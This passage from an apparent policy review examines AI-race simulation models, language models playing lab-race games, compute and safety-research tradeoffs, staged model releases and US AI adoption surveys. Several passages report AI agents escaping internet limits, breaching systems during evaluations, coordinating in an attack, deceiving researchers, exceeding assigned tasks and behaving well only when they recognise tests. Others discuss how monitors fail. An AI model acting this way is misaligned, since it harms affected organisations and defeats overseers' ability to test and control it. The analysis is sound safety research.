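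The model fits better when imitation is very weak and developers often switch strategy at random. In the best fit, β is 0.01, so a developer copies someone who earns 50 points more with a probability of only 62 percent. Cimpeanu and colleagues use β = 1, which makes such copying almost certain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for strong imitation, which the original model and the network results both depend on. It also isn't a direct test of imitation, since each participant played one race against one rival and never saw how other pairs did.

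The set of strategies also leaves out being unsafe only occasionally, which can be attractive. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival is always safe. A player who is unsafe just once wins the race with a 10 percent risk of losing everything, for an expected payoff of about 99. Being safe throughout yields 59, and being unsafe throughout yields 12. Being unsafe once does far better because the smallest lead wins the whole prize, while the risk rises only in proportion to the number of unsafe rounds. This may help explain why participants were often unsafe even at the highest risk.

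The same problem affects the zone above 78 percent in the original model, where safety is supposed to prevail without regulation. In a race of 100 steps, a developer that is unsafe in only two rounds finishes one round before an always-safe rival. If p is 90 percent, its probability of disaster is 1.8 percent. A population of always-safe developers would be vulnerable to this strategy, so the finding that high-risk races need no regulation may hold only when developers must choose between being safe in every round and being safe in none.

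### Language models playing the labs

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models as players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player race. They also ran versions with three to five players, using two small OpenAI models.

Before interpreting any behaviour, they checked whether a model could follow the game. They tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model released in 2024 that wasn't among the seven, and it gave 685 answers.

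| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Knowing the rules therefore didn't mean the model could apply them over several rounds. Showing it the result of a calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52 to 76 percent. Larger and newer models may do much better, but the study doesn't establish how well the other seven understood the race.

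The story in the prompt also affected the Qwen model's choices. When the prompt described the race as technology development, the model never chose the unsafe option at any level of risk. Under other stories with identical rules, it chose the unsafe option up to about a third of the time. A modeller who used only the technology story might conclude that the model was cautious.

The seven models differed widely in how often they made unsafe choices. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

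A model can have a similar average to humans and still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and human players produced all eleven. Every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two patterns. More than half of the GPT-5.4-nano sequences fitted none of the eleven, even though that model's average was closest to the human one. A simulation that replaced people with copies of one model would therefore lose most of the variety in how people play.

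The models also responded to different things. A rival's last move was the best predictor of unsafe choices for humans and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it barely predicted GPT-5-nano's choices. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Because both players were copies of the same model, they made similar choices, and each appeared to be following the other.

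Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models made unsafe choices. With three, four and five players, the rates were 16, 27 and 22 percent for GPT-5-nano and 84, 87 and 84 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. These figures can't confirm or refute Han and colleagues' prediction that more competitors make unsafe development more likely. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

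Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to unsafe choices. A modeller who assigns personalities to simulated executives may therefore be deciding the result in advance.

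This is also a problem for simulations in which each company's own model plays that company. The result for a simulated OpenAI would depend on which of its models the researcher picked, because the two OpenAI models differed by 37 percentage points in the two-player race and by more than 60 in the larger races. This design still seems more realistic than using one model for every lab, and it would produce some variety. The Gemini results also don't show that Google is more reckless than Anthropic, because a model's moves in a short game aren't evidence of how its developer's executives make decisions.

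Language models may still be useful for finding errors in a game's instructions or suggesting strategies that a modeller has overlooked, since neither use requires them to resemble real decision-makers.

### Compute, release and safety spending

The developers in these simulations and experiments choose only whether to take precautions. They have no compute budget and don't decide when to release a system or how much to spend on safety. In the original model, precautions cost 1 a round, while a safe developer facing a safe rival earns 51. Developers therefore avoid precautions because of the lost speed rather than the cost, and a subsidy that covered the cost would change almost nothing in a short race.

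Gan's growth equation can be used to roughly link compute to the speed advantage. Halving the capability research share lengthens his takeoff period from 18 months to 22.1, so a lab that keeps the full share is about 1.23 times as fast as one that halves it. With three developers and that speed advantage, regulation helps when the risk is between 19 and 85 percent, a range that includes the 75 percent risk in Gan's full-speed scenario.

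The two models differ on the benefits of going slowly. Gan's labs learn about safety, but Han and colleagues' developers never do, so in their model a precaution in the first round reduces the danger exactly as much as one in the last. It can help explain why labs might not slow down together, but it can't be used to compare a pause now with a pause later, or to decide how much of the compute that a slower lab saves should go to safety research.

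## Do the assumptions fit machine-learned systems?

Gan's models can compare a pause now with a pause later, but they simplify how developers build AI systems with machine learning. They represent capability as a single number and hazard as a function of it. They also assume that compute speeds up research at a known rate, that safety knowledge lasts, and that safety research is separate from capability research.

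### Capability as one number

Gan's capability index rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The closest real measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Its publisher, Epoch AI, scores GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*) and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, at 167 (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The best score has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by roughly 15 points a year, so one index describes the overall trend reasonably well.

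A single measure of capability can hide large differences between abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capability, which helps AI improve the algorithms behind AI, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capability could advance first, because a computer can quickly check whether a change makes an algorithm more efficient, while the results of much other work are hard to check. AI research could then accelerate while most other work changed little.

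In Gan's equations, a single number determines research speed, hazard and the quality of customer services. If a narrow capability improved faster than the rest, an index based on ordinary work would not show the acceleration. Customers would also lose less from a delay, because the finished system would be only slightly better at their tasks. Under Gan's formula, this smaller loss favours taking compute for safety from capability research rather than from customers.

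A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair basis for comparing models. A regulator worried about danger might care more about the higher one, since users can choose the better harness.

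In Gan's models, a pause freezes capability, but a better harness could make an existing model more capable without new training. Suppose a lab pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff period and keeps its usual safety share, but a new harness immediately lifts the paused model from 0 to the equivalent of 0.3 on the index (an invented figure). By Gan's equations, the year would add about 0.39 of cumulative hazard instead of 0.02. The pause would still remove 0.89 of later hazard, but its net benefit would fall by over 40 percent. A pause would therefore have to cover work on harnesses as well as training.

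Small errors in the index matter too. With the same safety knowledge, a model at 0.6 has about 1.8 times the state hazard of one at 0.5. If the index is mismeasured, a policy that changes compute shares at a capability milestone would change them on the wrong date. At full speed, the lab reaches 0.3 after 12.1 months and 0.4 after 13.8, so underestimating the index by 0.1 would delay a change planned for 0.3 by almost two months.

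Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, doubt that the numbers exist. They describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it, but point out that neither has an agreed measure on a single scale, so they use the gap to organise questions and don't calculate it. Gan's index is more useful for working out what follows from an assumption, but a regulator can't yet look up where a lab falls on it.

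### Compute, better models and the speed of research

In Gan's growth equation, research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute. A 1 percent increase in compute therefore raises research speed by about 0.5 percent at any level of compute, which is a constant elasticity of 0.5.

The evidence doesn't establish a number. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure how easily labs can substitute researchers for experimental compute. They found no public data on how much compute labs use to run AI models as researchers. They also expect elasticities to change as different inputs become scarce. If AI could do most of the thinking but labs lacked the compute to test its ideas, more AI labour would achieve little. Research speed would then depend mainly on compute for experiments, and the elasticity could move from 0.5 towards 1. Experiments already use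 most of the compute. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

The table shows what a different elasticity would mean for a lab that halves its research share. The delays follow from Gan's growth equation, refitted so that full speed still takes 18 months. The last column uses the switching points he reports, 0.31 and 0.85.

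| Elasticity | Delay from halving the research share | Cheaper source of compute for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 months | Capability research |
| 0.5 | 4.1 months | Depends on whether customers can use the freed compute |
| 0.9 | 5.3 months | Customers |

So the delay changes moderately, but the conclusion about who should give up compute can reverse. No existing measurement is precise enough to rule out the values at either end of the table.

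Better models also speed up research, which is ten times faster by the end of Gan's takeoff period. Cunningham and colleagues study this feedback through algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to reach a given capability. They collect two estimates of the yearly gain across the whole process of building a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold, which compound to about 6.5-fold and 32-fold over 18 months.

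Another estimate they cite covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general data. It puts gains at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Some improvements may therefore help only at large scale, in which case a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Gan's models can't represent this effect, because compute in them grows at the same rate under every policy.

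Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI can help find the next algorithm. But new ideas also become harder to find. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress keeps accelerating without extra staff or compute only if

(g_A / g_R) × a × b > 1.

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R is that of research effort. The elasticity a measures how much effective research effort rises with AI capability, and b measures how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. If research effort triples every year, for example, the first term is 1.1 if efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year and 2.1 if it rises tenfold. Using the higher of these two published estimates instead of the lower nearly doubles the strength of the whole loop.

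Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, gains of 9 percent per point compound to a 2.4-fold increase, and gains of 15 percent to a fourfold one. They call this a rough calculation and think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

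Gan's scenario assumes that the loop is already strong enough for capability to keep accelerating even if compute stopped growing. This doesn't conflict with the 9 percent estimate, because his takeoff period starts only once AI fully automates coding. But if better models gave research no extra speed and nothing else changed, the full-speed takeoff period would last 30 months instead of 18. A rule that made labs do research with older models would then not slow progress. The answer to the funding question is less sensitive to research speed. If research became 3 times as fast instead of 10, the switching point for customers' share after completion would rise from 63.5 to 78.6 percent. If it became 30 times as fast, the switching point would fall to 53.9 percent. In both cases, the better source would still depend on how much of the freed compute customers could use.

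In its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work led by AI is also a poor measure of how much faster research gets done. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to eliminate half of the total time.

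Acceleration may also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each part uses half of the compute. Making the improvable part ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55 percent of the original, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5 percent. However much AI improves that part, overall efficiency cannot more than double. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's potential speed can become at most twice as fast.

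A spurt would be hard to distinguish from a lasting acceleration while it was happening. A regulator who responded with a year's pause might use up most of the available delay just before progress slowed anyway. This mistake can't occur in Gan's model because its curve is smooth.

### How long safety knowledge lasts

Gan's baseline assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, which favours early work. Engineering experience also gives some support for starting early. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) cite an estimate for the US Department of Defense that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They also mention early internet protocols, whose designers gave little thought to security and left later users with high costs.

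An aircraft or a protocol keeps much of its original design, however, while a newly trained AI model may behave in ways its predecessors didn't. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but describe an argument for it that depends on this difference. It's often unclear whether safety results from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, so researchers may need to study frontier models. Stronger models could also do some of the safety research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, though it disbanded the responsible team in 2024. Google DeepMind also expects AI to help people oversee AI.

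If most progress in safety needs stronger models, slowing capability research also slows safety research, which weakens the case for spending most of the safety budget at the start. This doesn't make racing safe, because a lab could pause after building a stronger model and study it then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but as Gan points out, that claim doesn't give regulators a number they can use.

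Gan tests what happens if knowledge fades as capability rises. A lab that advances by an amount ΔF keeps a fraction e^(−d × ΔF) of its earlier knowledge, where d sets the rate of loss. With d = 0.69, half of the knowledge gained at the start is still useful at the end.

To see the effect, suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its research compute into safety. It learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, so it gains

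12 × 0.086 × 2.16 = 2.23 units.

Each unit divides the hazard by e, or about 2.7. If half of the knowledge fades by the end, the protection from the pause changes as follows.

| Capability reached | Knowledge from the pause still useful | The pause divides the hazard by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.23 units | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 units | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.12 units | 3.1 |

Losing half the knowledge reduces the protection by much more than half, from a factor of 9.3 to 3.1. If the knowledge lasts, Gan's pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half of it fades, the same pause lowers the probability only to 31 percent. The best starting date moves only slightly, from the first day to month 2.1, and the later start improves the result by just 0.03 percentage points.

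If half of the knowledge fades and safety research becomes three times as productive, a monthly risk ceiling is much harder to meet with one 12-month pause. At Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 a month, no starting date works. A lab that paused immediately would need 35.5 months of learning, and it would need 17.2 months even if knowledge lasted and productivity stayed constant. If the ceiling is 0.15 a month, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little useful knowledge for the final models, and after month 15.8 the lab has already exceeded the ceiling.

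Researchers could estimate this loss by applying an old technique, unadjusted, to a newer model. Suppose a monitoring tool catches 90 percent of harmful actions by one model and 70 percent by its successor, so the share it misses triples from 10 to 30 percent. In Gan's units, the tool's protection falls from ln(1/0.1), or 2.3, to ln(1/0.3), or 1.2. A drop of 20 percentage points in the detection rate therefore removes about half of the technique's value, which matches his pessimistic case.

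Knowledge may also fail suddenly. Many language models write out their reasoning, which people or other models can check for signs of harmful plans. This method would lose most of its value if later models reasoned in a form nobody could read. In Gan's scenario, the top fifth of the capability range contains 40 percent of the full-speed danger, so a technique that worked perfectly up to a capability of 0.8 and then failed would leave that 40 percent in place.

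Gan compares rules across ten versions of safety research, which differ, for example, in how fast its productivity grows and how long its results last. Compute floors lower the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause that moves research compute into safety also lowers it in all ten, by 21 to 68 points. The effect of a risk ceiling ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and that of a research-model lag from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. These results give a regulator who doesn't know which version is true a reason to prefer rules that start safety research early, even if knowledge partly fades. This reason no longer holds if early research produces almost nothing of lasting use.

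### Separating safety research from capability research

Real research projects often serve both safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the general capability that a safety project adds as a side effect "capabilities externalities." Training a model on human preferences can make it follow people's wishes, but people also prefer smarter models, so the training can make it more capable too. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, which is a capability, or making it more honest about what it believes. Capability research can also improve safety. Pretraining was developed to improve performance, but it also makes models more robust to unusual inputs.

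Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that research teams report how much a method improves a safety measure and how much it improves general performance. In their example, more accurate image-recognition models also tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs, but some methods improve detection without raising accuracy. An auditor could use these measurements to favour projects that mainly improve safety. They would work less well for research whose uses appear only later, when another lab combines it with something else.

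They also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capability to study long-term problems. They argue that many neglected problems don't require capability advances, and that safety researchers can wait for others to produce stronger models. But a rule that slowed all capability research would delay those models, so the reply is more convincing in an unregulated industry than during a slowdown.

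Gan calculates how much this uncertainty matters. His regulator must choose one constant split of compute before knowing which of 13 versions of safety research is true. Three of them include spillover, the leakage into capability research described earlier. The regulator picks the split with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best split for the true version.

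At the usual service budget, regret is at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten versions without spillover. It reaches 5.90 points with spillover, if customers can use all the compute that a finished lab frees. Learning in advance whether spillover exists would eliminate that regret, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. Spillover matters more because, when safety work also advances capability, the lab finishes sooner and customers lose less, so the regulator could have fit more safety research within the budget.

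A policy can have small regret and still be dangerous. If danger continues after the takeoff period, the chosen split leaves a 99.25 percent probability of catastrophe in one version, and knowing the truth would hardly have helped. Gan also considers only constant splits, so a regulator who could adjust the shares over time might gain more from learning about safety research.

Spillover helps in this calculation because the regulator wants the lab to finish on time. But it also shortens the takeoff period under the proposed compute floors from 33 months to 28, which is a problem for a regulator trying to slow the lab.

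The AI Futures Project's publication rule for safety research would spread any spillover to every lab. Suppose three labs each devote 5 percent of their compute to capability research and produce spillover worth another 5 percent. If all three publish and their results don't overlap, each lab effectively does capability research with 20 percent of its compute, and the takeoff period lasts 23.5 months, which eliminates more than half of the intended 15-month delay.

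Some overlap is likely, which would weaken this effect. Labs would also have a reason to choose safety projects with little spillover, since their rivals would benefit from the spillover too. Publication can therefore reduce deliberate cheating while making unavoidable spillover more harmful to a slowdown. Which effect is larger depends on how much useful safety research has little effect on capability, which Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements could help estimate.

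### Hazard as a function of capability

Gan's hazard curve is an assumption scaled to a judged probability. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a broader account of risk from engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

Hazard here means the source of danger, not a monthly probability, and the multiplication signs only mean that the three interact. An AI model with internet access exposes more of the world to its mistakes than an equally capable model without it. Sienicki and Sienicki also list autonomy, persistence and weak safeguards among the conditions that can make a capable system dangerous. More limited systems can also cause serious problems if enough people use them for important decisions.

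Organisational factors also affect risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika list safety culture, competitive pressure and the resources of safety teams among the causes of accidents, and warn against looking for one root cause. If a lab cuts its security staff, the danger it poses can rise even though its models stay the same. Gan's equations could represent this only as a loss of safety knowledge, even though that knowledge has not declined.

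Several incidents in 2026 began during evaluation or training, before release to customers was at issue, so rules that apply only at release would have come too late in each case. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced three real breaches to misconfigured evaluations. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

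None of these incidents was close to an irreversible loss of control, so they can't be used to estimate Gan's hazard directly. They fit his decision to count danger from training and internal use, but fit less well with his assumption that more safety research always lowers the hazard, because researchers testing for dangerous behaviour have to give a model chances to behave dangerously.

Early in the takeoff period, extra danger from testing hardly affects the case for a pause. When Gan's lab pauses at the start and moves its research compute into safety, the first month removes about 0.24 of later hazard and adds 0.002. Testing would have to make the paused model a hundred times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. By month 16.7, a pause adds as much hazard as it removes, so any extra danger from testing would make it harmful. Labs doing safety research late in the period would need much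 better containment.

Failures can also spread between copies of a model. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Correlation between agents' failures affects how often a lab sees warning signs. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of misbehaving in a given month. If they fail independently, at least one will misbehave in 63 percent of months, usually alone or with one other. If they all respond to the same trigger, all 1,000 will misbehave together, but in only 0.1 percent of months. The average is one misbehaving agent per month in both cases, but in the second the lab could run the system for decades without a warning.

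Correlation also weakens backup systems. Two monitors that each catch 90 percent of attacks together catch 99 percent if they fail independently. If both rely on the same underlying model and miss the same attacks, the second monitor adds nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that reliance on shared models and infrastructure could make failures correlated across important institutions.

The same problem affects Gan's formula for safety knowledge, in which each unit removes the same fraction of the remaining hazard. Two techniques that each halve the hazard therefore leave a quarter of it. This is correct if the second technique works equally well on the dangers that the first one missed, but known techniques may all fail on some dangers.

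A small gap of this kind could make a risk ceiling impossible to meet. If safety research can't affect 2 percent of the final model's unprotected state hazard of 2.82 a month, a hazard of 0.056 a month remains however long the lab learns, and that exceeds Gan's ceiling. The lab can comply only if the unaffected share is at most 1.7 percent. With such a gap, better estimates of average safety productivity wouldn't help, because the regulator needs to know what existing methods miss.

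Testing gives limited evidence about rare dangers even when a model behaves normally. After n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, so showing that it's below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that for an existential risk, no failure rate is low enough to justify ending efforts to reduce it, because a single failure is permanent. Cutting the failure rate tenfold would still make the expected time until a catastrophe ten times as long.

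More tests don't solve the problem if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, the tester will observe a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the tester will observe no failures, however many tests they run. A test can also contribute to harmful behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

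The consequences differ between policies. A regulator deciding whether safety compute should come from customers or capability research can tolerate a lot of uncertainty about the hazard curve, because the switching point stays between 61.8 and 65.3 percent across the several constructions Gan tries. Under a risk ceiling, a model that recognised tests could make the monthly hazard estimate too low just when the lab most needed to slow down. Compute floors don't depend on that estimate, but the regulator still has to judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

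## Do the assumptions fit how AI is released and adopted?

Most simulation models of AI policy use a single date for a new system's completion and release. In Gan's equations, customers receive each improvement as soon as the lab has it, and Qi's firms stop improving a product on the day they release it. Bostrom's timing model is an exception because its planner can hold back a finished system. In 2026, labs released their strongest models in stages or with different safeguards for different users, and OpenAI shelved one release altogether.

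### Releases in 2026

OpenAI was using GPT-6 Astra internally before anyone outside the company had access. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused any internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. In September, OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber capabilities.

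Anthropic restricted access even more in April. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but offered the model only to selected technology partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later sold one underlying model under two names, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, with different safeguards.

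OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report that the model tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said it cancelled the release because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what it had done (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rates this model's cyber risk as "critical", its highest level, and released it with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

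| Case | What a model would need to represent it |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Separate dates for internal use and for each stage of outside access |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | A separate hazard for each group of users, depending on its safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A test that can block release, while danger inside the lab continues |

With these additions, the state hazard becomes a sum over the lab and each group of users. A simulation can then compare shelving a release with releasing under safeguards, which it can't do with only one release date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model has a hazard of 0.020 a month, of which 0.008 comes from use inside the lab, 0.002 from approved partners and 0.010 from the public. Shelving the release prevents the last two parts, which total 0.012. Releasing it to everyone with safeguards that remove 80 percent of the public's part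 prevents 0.008, two thirds as much, and customers still get the model.

The single date also affects the estimated loss to customers. If every improvement in Gan's full-speed scenario reached customers two months late, they would be using a model at 0.60 on the capability index when the lab reached 1. By his formula, their service would then be worth 37 percent less. Over the 18 months they would lose about 14 percent of the service's value, which is more than the 11.5 percent loss that Gan's regulator allows a safety policy to cause. The lag would not improve safety in his equations, because the hazard starts as soon as the lab has the model. A real lab could use those two months to test the model and add safeguards.

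### The S-shaped adoption curve

Once a product is on sale, adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up as people see others using it, and levels off when few potential users remain. Frank Bass described this pattern in 1969 with an equation for sales of consumer durables:

dA/dt = (p + qA)(1 − A).

A is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, p is the rate at which people adopt independently of others, and q measures how strongly existing users influence the rest. The last factor shrinks as fewer people are left to adopt.

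For example, if p is 0.02 and q is 0.4 a year, adoption starts at a rate of 2 percent of eventual adopters a year. The rate rises to 8 percent when a fifth have adopted and 11 percent when half have, then falls to 6.8 percent when four fifths have. If p is zero, all growth comes from imitation and the curve is logistic.

A is the share of eventual adopters that have already adopted, so a modeller has to choose what share of firms will eventually use AI before using the equation. When 20 percent of firms use AI, A is 0.2 if every firm eventually will and 0.4 if only half will.

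### What the Census figures can predict

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. About 18 percent said yes in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026. If adoption follows a logistic curve, the odds A/(1 − A) grow by the same percentage each month, where A is the share of eventual adopters that already use AI. If all firms eventually adopt AI, the odds rose from 0.220 to 0.282 over these eight months, or by 3.2 percent a month. At that rate, adoption would reach 40 percent (odds of 0.667) after another 27 months. If only half of firms ever adopt AI, it would take 39 months, because 40 percent of firms would then be four fifths of all eventual adopters.

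*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives newer figures for AI use of 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The table gives the time from the last survey used until 40 percent of firms use AI. Its last row assumes that firms don't influence one another (q = 0).

| Curve | From the figures up to July 2026 | From the figures up to October 2026 |
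|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 100% ceiling | 27 months | 17 months |
| Logistic, 50% ceiling | 39 months | 25 months |
| No imitation, 100% ceiling | 42 months | 26 months |

With a 100 percent ceiling, the logistic forecast moves from late 2028 to March 2028. Rounding in the earlier figures explains about two months of that change. A logistic curve fitted in May 2026 would have reached 40 percent even later, in mid-2029. At that point, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that use had hovered between 17 and 20 percent since December. Adoption then rose by 5.1 percentage points in five months, compared with 2.2 points in the previous five and a half. An S-curve predicts some acceleration at this stage, but less than what occurred.

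More surveys of the same kind won't soon show where the ceiling on adoption is. The two logistic curves through the newer figures differ by less than 0.2 points in late April 2026, halfway between the end points. That gap is much smaller than the 1.4-point fall in the measured rate between two consecutive surveys in January and February. A curve with a ceiling of 30 percent also fits both end points, and adoption would then never reach 40 percent.

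Changes to the Census Bureau's survey question about AI use make longer comparisons unreliable. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes two of these changes. In November 2025, the bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions", which nearly doubled reported use, according to TechInformed. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". The measured rate fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording and rose to 25.0 percent in the second. Two surveys are too few to show whether the new wording mattered, so a modeller shouldn't fit one curve across the change.

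A single curve also hides large differences between firms. In Willison's analysis, AI use over the six surveys to early October averaged 40.7 percent among businesses with at least 250 employees and 21.1 percent among those with five to nine. Large businesses have therefore already passed the level that the curves predict for 2028 or later. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption at 18 percent of firms between November 2025 and January 2026, but at 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. A model of how AI affects workers should start from the employment-weighted figure.

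For the near future, firms' own plans may be a better guide than any adoption curve. Respondents in that paper's survey expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months, and the measured rate was between 20.6 and 21.8 percent from mid-May to late July. Such forecasts haven't always been accurate. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study in which businesses in 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. These plans also cover only six months, so they can't show where adoption will level off.

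### Access, use, depth and economic effect

The Census question measures whether a business used AI at all. A business can have access to AI without using it, and one that uses AI may not rely on it. Even a business that relies on AI may not earn more as a result. Counts of weekly users have the same limitation, since a person who asks a chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day.

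Survey estimates of AI use vary widely with the question and who answers it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work, while 18 percent of firms reported using AI. Some employees may use it without their employer knowing, and a survey of firms counts each large employer only once. The US Chamber of Commerce found that 66 percent of small businesses use AI, according to *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business). A Goldman Sachs survey found 86 percent, but it covered only graduates of the bank's training programme for small businesses.

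Far fewer small businesses use AI extensively than use it at all. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 18 percent of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* adds that 63 percent of them used AI daily, but only 18 percent used agents, and 73 percent paid nothing or less than $100 a month. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a separate survey in which 88 percent of small and medium-sized businesses had tried AI and 44 percent used it frequently.

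The economic effect is harder to establish. In the PYMNTS survey, 44 percent of businesses reported a positive financial impact and 27 percent reported none so far. Businesses whose revenue had grown were almost twice as likely to use AI frequently as those whose revenue was flat, but that may be because growing businesses have more money and more work to try it on. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up agents had risen from 27 to 40 percent in a year. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

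Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software developers, whose work leaves detailed records. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the study, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Developers still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and faster coding helps little with those steps.

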